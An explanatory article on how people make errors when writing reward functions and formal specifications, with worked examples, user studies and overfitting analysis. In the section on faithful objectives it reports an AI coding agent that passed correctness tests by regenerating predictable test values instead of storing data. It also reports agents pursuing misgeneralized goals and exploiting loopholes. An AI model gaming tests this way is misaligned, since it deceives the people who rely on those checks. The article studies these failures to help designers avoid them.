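# Human errors in writing reward functions and formal specifications

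## What a written objective says, and where it can go wrong

Reward functions and formal specifications are two ways of telling an automated system what to do. A reward function assigns a number to each step the system takes, and the system learns by trial and error to make the total as high as it can over time. A formal specification is a statement in a logical language, often about which conditions must hold and in what order, and a planning program searches for behaviour that makes the statement true. Engineers use reward functions to train robots, driving software and game-playing programs, and formal specifications to direct robots and to check hardware and software.

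To write a reward function or a formal specification, a person has to turn an intention into a text, and the machine works from that text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this task "specification" and notes that its difficulty varies. A designer can describe fairly easily which tiles of a picture test contain a traffic light, but for many other tasks precise mathematical language does not capture the nuances of what the designer wants. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that even trained people make mistakes when writing rewards (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*), and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found the same for formulas (*Little Tricky Logic*).

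A small task shows how reward functions and formal specifications work. A robot must carry a parcel from a store room to an office. The direct route takes three steps, and the second ends on a wet floor. A dry route takes six. The robot's owner wants it to deliver the parcel and stay off the wet floor.

### The task as rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. The learner, or agent, acts in an environment. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel. An action is something the agent can choose to do, such as rolling forward one square. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is one complete run of states and actions.

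The agent's target is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole trajectory. Later rewards often count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales a reward down once for every step of delay (a value of exactly 1 means no discounting). For a trajectory τ the discounted return is

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward function, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. Because chance may affect what happens, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

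Suppose the owner writes these rewards: −1 for every step, a further −4 if the step ends on the wet floor, and +10 in place of the usual −1 for the step that delivers the parcel and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns −1, then −5, then 10:

−1 + (0.9 × −5) + (0.81 × 10) = −1 − 4.5 + 8.1 = 2.6

The dry route earns −1 five times and then 10, for a return of about 1.8, so the best policy drives across the wet floor. The owner may have thought of the −4 as a ban, but it only reduces the direct route's return, and here not by enough to make the dry route better. If the owner sets γ to 1 and keeps the rewards the same, the direct route earns 4 and the dry route earns 5, so the best policy takes the dry route. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective. This is easy to overlook because, as Booth and colleagues observe, practitioners typically choose γ to suit the learning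 algorithm.

Someone judging the robot would probably count the parcels that arrived by a dry route rather than add up these numbers. That count is the task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about, as distinct from the reward used in training. In its simplest form, it gives a trajectory 1 for success and 0 for anything else. A designer could use the metric as the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto lean toward this in the standard textbook, where they write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

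Designers seldom follow this advice, because a metric that rewards only success is hard to learn from. An untrained robot wanders, almost never reaches the office, and scores 0 run after run, so its scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Driving has the same difficulty. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that much of a drive's value comes at its end, when it is hard to work out which actions over the past minutes or hours produced it. Designers therefore write dense rewards, which arrive at most steps, such as a penalty for time or a bonus for getting closer. Adding such hints is called reward shaping. Dense rewards can make learning much faster, but they also create a new objective, which the algorithm optimizes instead, and Knox and colleagues point out that even a perfect optimizer is only as good as the metric it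 optimizes.

Roy (2024) notes in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most published work in the field reports results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function. Many researchers therefore never have to write one. The difficulty arises in real applications, where somebody has to choose the reward values.

### The task as a formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for stating what must be true now, next, always, eventually or until something else becomes true. Its smallest parts are propositions, which are true or false in a given state, such as *office* ("the robot is in the office") and *wet* ("the robot is on the wet floor"). A trace lists the propositions that are true in each state of a trajectory. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which in LTL never ends.

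Formulas combine propositions with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and four operators about time. In the examples below, exactly one of *hall*, *wet* and *office* is true in each state, and the last state shown repeats forever.

| Operator | When it holds | Example | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (always) | G x: x holds in every state | G ¬wet | hall, hall, office … | hall, wet, office … |
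| F (eventually) | F x: x holds in at least one state, now or later | F office | hall, office, hall … | hall, wet, hall … |
| X (next) | X x: x holds in the next state | X wet | hall, wet, office … | wet, hall, office … |
| U (until) | x U y: y holds at some point, and x holds in every state before it | hall U office | hall, hall, office … | hall, hall, hall … |

The operators also apply to whole formulas, which gives the language most of its power. Greenman and colleagues define the exact rules using T≫k, the trace T with its first k states removed. G(Q) holds for T if Q holds for T≫k for every k, and F(Q) holds if Q holds for T≫k for some k. X(Q) holds if Q holds for T≫1. Q₀ U Q₁ holds if, for some k, Q₁ holds for T≫k and Q₀ holds for T≫j for every j smaller than k. The order of operators therefore matters. G F office is true when the robot keeps returning to the office forever, while F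 G office is true when, from some moment on, it never leaves.

The owner's task becomes

F office ∧ G ¬wet

The direct route makes this formula false at its second step, however much time it saves, while the dry route makes it true. A formula like this has no numerical penalties, so the problem with the −4 cannot arise, but others can. For example, a robot that waits in the store room for an hour before setting out satisfies the formula exactly as well as one that leaves at once. Signal temporal logic (STL), which is related to LTL but handles measured quantities and explicit time intervals, lets an author add a deadline to the F operator.

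Longer formulas leave more room for the text and its description to drift apart. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) offers this one for an agent with three places to visit and a dangerous state D:

F(A ∧ X(F(B ∧ X(F(C))))) ∧ G(¬D)

The paper explains the formula as a requirement to "loop around" the places in sequence while avoiding D. But the formula requires only one pass, so an agent can satisfy it by visiting A, B and C once and then staying somewhere safe. To require endless rounds, the formula would need another G in front of the first F.

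LTLf has the same syntax as LTL but applies to traces that end. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, compares the two. Under LTLf, G covers the states up to the last one, whatever F and U require to happen eventually must happen by the last state, and X requires that a next state exist. (A variant called weak next drops that requirement.) G X hall is therefore false of every finite trace, since the last state has no successor. G F office and F G office, which differ over infinite traces, both mean that the robot is in the office at the end.

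The finite reading can also be much more convenient. In an example from the same paper, a philosopher who wants ice cream has to eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(w → F e) is enough, where w means "wants to eat" and e means "is eating". Plain LTL needs another proposition for "melted", and clauses stating that the ice cream starts out solid, that it eventually melts and stays melted, and that the philosopher eats it before then.

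*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the basic method for giving a robot a formula as its goal. The method translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying it, combines the automaton with a model of the moves the robot can make, and searches for a path that leads into an acceptable endless cycle. A learning agent aims to satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability, as *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal. A common way to train such an agent, which *Do It for HER* (2026) describes for LTLf, is to let an automaton track progress and determine the reward. None of these methods checks whether the formula was the right one. Greenman and colleagues stress that an author who misunderstands a formula has no safeguard, because the tool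 will apply it regardless.

### Faithful objectives

A written objective is faithful if the best possible behaviour under it is the behaviour its author wanted. For a reward function, the best behaviour is the one with the highest expected return. For a formula, it is any behaviour that makes the formula true, or most likely to be true where chance plays a part. Faithfulness does not depend on the learner's skill, so the robot's rewards with γ = 0.9 are unfaithful even if a badly trained robot happens to take the dry route.

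Many behaviours may tie for best, particularly when the objective is a formula, and the machine may produce any of them, so the author has to be content with them all. The formula F office ∧ G ¬wet sets no deadline, so it suits an owner who does not mind when the parcel arrives but not one who needs it by noon.

A written objective can become unfaithful to its author's intent while the author is still deciding what outcome to ask for. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper on software that AI agents write, that people often find it easier to judge a concrete behaviour than to state the general rule behind it. People also find out what they want by watching a system work. A company may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure one. The robot's owner may notice only when the robot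 takes the dry route that it runs through a meeting room, and that this matters too.

An author can also know the outcome they want but write text that doesn't match it. The −4 is one example. Krentsel and colleagues report another, in which their requirements for a program that stores values and returns them on request left out that it must store what its users give it. An agent asked to speed up the program achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them.

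Krentsel and colleagues treat deciding what outcome is wanted and writing it down as one "requirement gap", on the ground that intent has no authoritative record apart from the requirements themselves. Separating the two is useful for studying human error, because an experimenter can choose the outcome in advance, give it to participants, and compare it with what they write. Booth and colleagues do this with a fixed task metric, and Greenman and colleagues with an English sentence. The discussion below mainly concerns errors in writing. These experiments measure such errors under favourable conditions, because for many real tasks, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge, specifying the metric is itself a hard problem.

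A formal proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is the right one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI-written software, leaves that question to human approval, so the answer depends on whether a person reads the specification correctly.

Finally, a correct specification can still lead to a bad policy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes learners that pick up an undesired goal from a correct specification, perform well in training, and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts one example, in which an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which was nearly equivalent during training. Checking the reward for mistakes would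 not have revealed the problem, because the reward was correct. A correct formula can fail in a similar way if the robot's sensor misses clear water, because the planner will then treat a wet floor as dry.

Researchers at DeepMind draw similar distinctions. Analytics India Magazine reports their terms as the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Errors in writing an objective make the design specification differ from the ideal one.

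### Mistakes and misconceptions

Two people can write the same wrong formula for different reasons. Greenman and colleagues use a distinction from educational psychology between mistakes and misconceptions. A mistake is an error, which may come from tiredness, a misread question or a slip of the hand. A misconception is a wrong idea about the subject that produces the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a child who thinks that × means addition will answer 7 to 4 × 3 and make the same mistake on the next multiplication problem.

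The finished text often does not show which of the two caused an error. Tumova and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must patrol a kitchen, stay within range of the wifi and avoid an epoxy floor. The last requirement seems to have been printed as ¬G epoxy. That formula excludes only a robot that stays on the epoxy forever, so a robot that crosses it twice a day would satisfy it. The ban they describe should be written G ¬epoxy. The same article defines G correctly a few paragraphs earlier, so a slip is much the more likely explanation, but the same formula in a beginner's homework could be either kind of error.

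To tell a slip from a misconception, a researcher has to connect the error to what its author was thinking. One way to do this is with a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test in which each wrong answer matches a particular misconception. Rereading will often catch a slip, but it is less likely to catch a misconception, because the author rereads the text with the same wrong idea that produced it. Similarly, a reward designer who drops a minus sign may notice it the next morning, but one who believes that γ affects only the speed of learning can check every number on the list and still send the robot across the wet floor.

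## Giving numbers to states: the error of judging each moment by itself

A finished reward function seldom shows what its author was thinking, so Booth and colleagues asked people to think aloud while writing one. They recruited 30 participants at four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Participants counted as experts if they had researched reinforcement learning methods, used them in research, or passed a course that covered them in depth.

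Each session lasted an hour and paid $40, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. Participants chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents. After each run they could watch the agent, look at graphs of its progress, and change anything they liked. Five minutes before the end they submitted their best combination.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

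The agent moves around a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each of 200 steps it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and relieves thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% at each step. Participants had to make the agent eat as much as possible, so the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and walks back.

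A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. It cannot depend on the agent's position. The table shows the task metric written as a reward function, along with the reward functions of two participants, P23 and P25. "Fed" means not hungry.

| State of the agent | Task metric | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
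| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participants could therefore have answered correctly by assigning a reward of 1 to the two fed states and 0 to the other two. Every available algorithm could learn from these rewards, but 97% of participants shaped theirs by adding hints the task did not need.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward with value iteration, which calculates the best policy from an environment's known rules instead of learning it by trial and error. They calculated one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor, and another from the task metric. If both policies scored equally well on the metric over 100 test runs, the reward was valid for that placement of food and water. The test comes close to measuring whether the objective is faithful because it leaves out any luck or difficulty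 in training.

Of the 30 participants, 25 (83%) had written a reward that was valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) had written one that was valid with them in opposite corners. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid. Four of the 12 and ten of the 18 passed the opposite-corners test.

Some participants may never have seen the hard case, in which food and water are in opposite corners. The notebook placed them at random for each new agent, and four of the 12 possible placements are of this kind. If all placements were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one. But the instructions called for a reward that works wherever the food and water are.

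### Ranking the states

Booth and colleagues labelled each statement in the session transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. In choosing their numbers, some participants relied on folklore, such as the belief that the scale of the rewards matters, while others reasoned from the rules, followed intuition or guessed. Half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing their reward. P5, for example, realised that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply while the agent walked back to the water.

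In 83% of sessions, the participant ranked the four states from best to worst and picked numbers to match. P25 gave the maximum, 1, to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the minimum, −1, to being both. P25 also judged being free of thirst better than being free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being only hungry and −0.35 to being only thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. P28 also ranked the states, and decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to one of the middle ones.

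Only 30% of participants mentioned that reward accumulates, or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues conclude that neglecting the total was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They call this habit myopic because participants judged each moment by itself, while the algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward.

The best policy for a reward depends on how long the agent spends in each state, and a ranking of states contains no information about time. A state with a middling reward can be better than the highest-ranked state if the agent can stay there as long as it likes but can reach the highest-ranked state only after a long walk through low-reward states.

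### P23's reward in numbers

P23's reward is valid only when food and water are close together. On the 4 × 4 grid, they can be three to nine steps apart. The estimate below compares an agent that stays at the water with one that shuttles between water and food. It is calculated from the rules of the task and is not a result from the study.

After a drink, the agent stays free of thirst for ten steps on average. If it stays at the water, it therefore spends about ten steps of each cycle in the state "hungry, not thirsty" and one in "hungry and thirsty".

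A shuttling agent sets out for the food after each drink and turns back as soon as it gets thirsty. It reaches food d steps away before that happens with probability 0.9^d, which is 73% for three steps and 39% for nine. Once there, it eats ten times on average. The walk back takes 10 × (1 − 0.9^d) steps on average, counting the trips it breaks off early, and it spends one more step at the water before the drink takes effect. An average cycle then looks like this:

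| | Stay at the water | Shuttle, 3 steps apart | Shuttle, 9 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps hungry and thirsty | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Steps hungry, not thirsty | 10.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Steps fed but thirsty | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Steps fed, not thirsty | 0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Steps in the whole cycle | 11.0 | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| **Average reward per step, P23** | **0.45** | **0.62** | **0.39** |
| **Average reward per step, P25** | **0.18** | **0.32** | **−0.08** |
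| **Share of steps fed** | **0** | **53%** | **23%** |

With P23's reward, shuttling earns more than staying when the food is near (0.62 against 0.45) and less when it is far (0.39 against 0.45). In the far layout, the agent that maximizes this reward never eats, although a shuttling agent would be fed on almost a quarter of its steps. P25's numbers give the same pattern.

The calculation ignores discounting, the agent's first trip and the cut-off at 200 steps. It also assumes that thirst can return while the agent keeps drinking. If constant drinking prevented thirst altogether, staying would earn P23's agent 0.5 per step, and neither comparison would change.

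The same calculation shows how far P23 was from a valid reward. If only the reward for "hungry, not thirsty" changes, shuttling is better in the near layout when that reward is below about 0.76, and in the far layout when it is below about 0.38. P23's value of 0.5 therefore works only in the near layout. A value of 0.35 would have worked in both and kept the four states in practically the same order.

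P23 was one of the few who thought about accumulation. They said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". Yet the reward reported for P23 gives that state +0.5. The remark is also only partly right, because the sign of the number does not matter in this task. Every run lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.5 from all four of P23's values would lower every policy's total by 100 and leave the best policy unchanged. The best policy depends on the gaps between the values and the time the agent spends in each state.

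The study covers one artificial task with only four numbers to set, and its participants were mostly students who had an hour. A professional with weeks might find such an error by watching the agent fail. But real tasks have far more terms to balance, and often no agreed metric to check them against. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often working engineers write invalid rewards. The transcripts are more informative because they link the invalid rewards to a way of thinking that most participants shared.

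Separately, Booth and colleagues also found that many participants tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the full definition of it. Rewards like P23's, which are right only in some layouts, fit this view.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

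P25's ranking is reasonable in one respect: an agent that isn't thirsty has better prospects, because it can go and eat, while a thirsty one must first find water. Reinforcement learning treats prospects separately from reward, as the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. The algorithm works out values from the rewards. If a designer also writes the prospects into the reward, the agent is rewarded for being able to eat, even if it never does.

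Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how much damage this confusion can do. In the "common" state the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to the "instrumental goal", where it can stay indefinitely but gets a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on.

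Suppose the designer gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 instead of −1 because it leads to the prize. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 (values chosen for illustration), a full round takes 102 steps on average and collects 1,050, or about 10 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal collects 50 per step, so the agent stays there. Under the true reward, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

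Marklund and colleagues also prove a general result about this example. They consider a written reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V\*:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Here β, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how much the author has confused the two. For any fixed β, however small, the best policy under r̂ is the worst policy under r if M is large enough and ε is small enough, so slight confusion can do as much harm as complete confusion.

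The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever two conditions hold. First, some states must give high reward but be hard to revisit often. Second, other states must give below-average reward but leave the agent well placed to earn more later, and the agent must be able to stay in them. Hungry Thirsty meets both conditions, and the first holds more strongly the farther the food is from the water. This may be why the opposite-corner layouts exposed so many more invalid rewards.

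### When novices hand out the rewards

People without technical training can also give rewards directly by watching an agent and reacting to what it does. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied trainers who pressed one key to reward an agent and another to punish it. A program turned the key presses into a model that predicts the trainer's reward for each action in each state, and the agent used the model as its reward function.

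In data from two earlier experiments, on Tetris and on driving a simulated car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more positive reward than negative.

Praise can keep an agent from finishing a task that ends at a goal. If the agent can walk in a circle and get slightly more reward than punishment on each lap, it can accumulate reward forever, whereas reaching the goal ends the reward. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. With γ = 1, its return is infinite, so it exceeds any reward for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, a loop that gives 0.5 per step still has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. When they trained agents on the reward models of 19 car trainers, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18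 did at γ = 0.99.

Those 19 people had trained agents that considered only the immediate reward, so they had no chance to notice the problem and adapt. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 online workers each taught a simulated robot to find water in a gridworld. Each worker's agent used one of five discount factors. The higher the discount factor, the fewer agents learned the task. At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers switched to giving more punishment than praise. One worker, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Still, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who mostly punished.

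One remedy is to set γ = 0, so that the agent considers only immediate reward, as the trainer does. The agent then takes the action that the trainer would praise most and uses the grades as the trainer intends, but the trainer has to teach every move. Knox and Stone also tried changing the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the run, which let it keep collecting reward. In an endless task with γ below 1, adding a constant k to every reward raises every policy's return by the same k / (1 − γ), so uniformly generous grading does not change which policy is best.

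With this change, agents with γ = 0.99 learned roughly as well as short-sighted ones and learned more about the purpose of the task. When the researchers blocked the usual route, nine of the 19 successful agents at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, but none with γ below 0.9 did. The change worked well for an agent that recalculated the value of every state many times between steps, which is feasible in a world of 30 squares. But an agent that mostly updated the states near its current position, as many algorithms for larger problems do, performed much worse.

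Novices' rewards also depend on what the learner did earlier. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, a second saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, all three groups saw it take the roundabout route.

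The first step of that round was therefore the same for everyone, but the ratings differed. Workers who had seen the bad dog gave the step +9.8 on average, those who had seen the roundabout dog −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog −10.8. Ratings varied widely within each group, and the last two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but the difference in sign between the first group and the other two is clear.

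These workers seem to have graded improvement. No fixed reward function can represent these grades, because it gives the same step the same number every time. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest reading the grades as estimates of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner currently tends to do. They designed a learning algorithm on that basis. The workers' feedback is an error only if a program treats it as an ordinary reward.

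### Whether practice or instruction helps

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, tested whether novices can learn to set rewards properly. Twenty participants rewarded individual movements of a robot arm that was supposed to reach a target. Each saw the arm's position and a proposed movement, then chose a number with a slider. The researchers knew the correct number because they had defined the task by a reward function that subtracts points for distance from the target and for large movements.

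In this function, the direction of a movement has no effect on its immediate reward, which the paper calls counterintuitive. A movement towards the target raises later rewards, because the distances that follow are smaller. One training example shows a large movement that lands exactly on the target and gets the lowest reward of all, −100. Anyone who grades a movement by where it leads will get this example wrong. P25 made a similar mistake by rewarding the agent for its prospects.

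Half of the participants saw the correct reward beside their own during a series of exercises. Their error on the task fell by 83%, and the robots they taught followed the ideal path much more closely. The other half did the same exercises without seeing the correct rewards and did not improve significantly. The trained group's error also fell by 64% on a second task, reaching a line, for which they had received no guidance, although the improvement in the robot's movements was not statistically significant. Instruction can therefore help, at least with rewards of one mathematical form, but it requires someone who already knows the right reward for the training task.

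Watching an agent train does not always give a designer enough feedback to correct the reward. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, asked 12 graduate students with varying experience of machine learning and robotics to write a reward for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward. With a standard learning algorithm, their final rewards reached a typical score of 0.44, where 1 is the score of the benchmark's own carefully engineered reward. Two students' final rewards had the sign of the distance term reversed, apparently by mistake, so the arm earned reward for moving away from the cabinet.

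The 0.44 reflects both rewards that specify the wrong goal and rewards that are merely hard to learn from, so it does not measure validity as the Hungry Thirsty test does. Lee and colleagues raised it to 0.94 with an algorithm that also receives the task metric. It trains one policy on the written reward alone and a second on both the reward and the metric, and puts more weight on the metric whenever the second policy does worse than the first on the task. This reduces the harm from a bad reward, but only for designers who can state the metric.

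### What to compute before training

A designer can catch many of these errors with arithmetic. The method is to list the behaviours that the agent could keep up for a long time and compare what each one earns. The list should include the intended behaviour and also the lazy ones: standing still, walking in a circle, and lingering at every place that pays a reward for partial progress. Without discounting, the figure to compare is the total reward for one cycle divided by the number of steps in it. With discounting, a cycle of L steps that repeats forever is worth

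$$\frac{r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{L-1}r_{L-1}}{1-\gamma^{L}}$$

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at its successive steps. If any unwanted behaviour comes out ahead, the reward is unfaithful.

If the task can end, the designer should also compare the return from the best loop with the return from finishing. A positive reward for ordinary steps can make an agent avoid the goal, while a heavy penalty can make it hurry towards any ending, even a bad one.

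The comparison needs repeating in several layouts, especially those where the real goal is farthest away or hardest to reach. P23's reward passes in the near layout and fails in the far one. Difficult layouts can be hard to recognise. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that searches for situations in which a written reward might go wrong. One situation it found, an almost empty road with two other vehicles, made a simulated self-driving car crash. In tests with simulated designers, the search led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by apparent difficulty.

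It also helps to check whether each number rewards something the author wants for its own sake. The procedure for non-experts in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) begins this way, by reducing the aims of a task to its fundamental objectives and choosing measurable outcomes that capture them. In Hungry Thirsty the only such objective is eating, so the two hungry states would get the same number, and the agent would gain nothing by waiting at the water.

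For a small environment, value iteration can replace the hand-made list because it finds the best of all possible behaviours. The participants' notebook showed the task metric, their own reward's return and a map of where the agent had spent its time, all of which describe an agent that is still learning. It did not show what a perfect learner would do with their four numbers. The researchers calculated that only afterwards.

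## Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study tried more than one reward. They trained an agent, watched it, changed some numbers and trained again. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, break this process into four steps: write a candidate reward, pick a learning algorithm, train a policy, and, if the policy isn't right, edit the reward and repeat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies automated versions of the process, mentions that it is jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

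### How common the loop is

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 had used trial and error to refine their latest one. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published papers on reinforcement learning for driving how they had arrived at their rewards. For all eight papers whose process was described, the researchers had written a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Both samples are small, but the answers were nearly unanimous.

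The survey also asked how people judged a reward and what they did when the agent's behaviour disappointed them. Respondents could choose several answers.

| | Respondents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| **How they judged a reward** | |
| Watched the agent after training | 18 |
| Plotted a performance metric over time | 15 |
| Watched the agent during training | 12 |
| Plotted the return from the reward they were editing | 6 |
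| Scored example trajectories | 2 |
| **What they did about poor behaviour** | |
| Learning had stalled, so they changed the reward | 13 |
| Learning had stalled, so they changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 |
| The agent was using a loophole, so they changed the reward | 7 |
| They saw no poor behaviour | 4 |

Only two people scored example trajectories, which is the only method in the table that tests a reward without a learner. A trained agent's behavior depends on the reward, the algorithm, its settings and the length of training, so someone watching it cannot easily tell which of them caused a failure. Seven people edited the reward to close a loophole, correcting which behavior it rewarded, while 13 changed the objective to help the learner because learning had stalled.

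Trial and error does catch some errors. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that the designers had noticed any such behaviour and tuned it away. They still object to the practice on principle, because a problem should not be adjusted to suit one candidate solution. They also object that the designer tests the reward in one narrow situation and then uses it in others, often including a much longer final training run.

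### What reward overfitting means

In most of machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on the examples used to train it and badly on new ones. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings, and the task without its reward function. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider range in which somebody might use it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if another reward r₂ exists such that

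$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)]>\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)]<\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

Here M(τ) is the task metric's score for a trajectory τ, and π with subscripts r and D is the policy an agent learns from reward r in context D. The first line requires r₁ to give better average results than r₂ where the designer tuned it, and the second requires r₁ to give worse results across the wider range.

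Overfitting is different from unfaithfulness, since even a faithful reward is overfit if only one algorithm learns well from it. An unfaithful reward can pass every test its designer runs if the learner is too weak to find the unwanted behaviour that would earn the most reward. The fault then appears when somebody trains for longer or switches to a better algorithm.

Whether overfitting matters depends on D. If an engineer will only ever use one algorithm with one group of settings, D is the same as D₁, the two inequalities contradict each other, and no reward is overfit. Overfitting does matter to researchers who compare algorithms, because a reward tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage. Booth and colleagues give the example of an ablation study, in which researchers remove a component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with the component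 in place, performance may drop without it even if the component has no general value.

### The same rewards with different learners

To measure how much a reward's success depends on the learner, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four Hungry Thirsty states one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that plainly favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The learning rate, α, sets how far each new experience moves the estimates.

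Neural-network algorithms take too long to train for a search of this size, so the researchers tested them on 107 rewards that participants had written during their sessions and that were valid in the easy layouts. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning and with three neural-network algorithms, A2C, DDQN and PPO.

An agent's score was the total number of training steps on which it was not hungry. The researchers ranked the rewards by average score in each context and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this statistic is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

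| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

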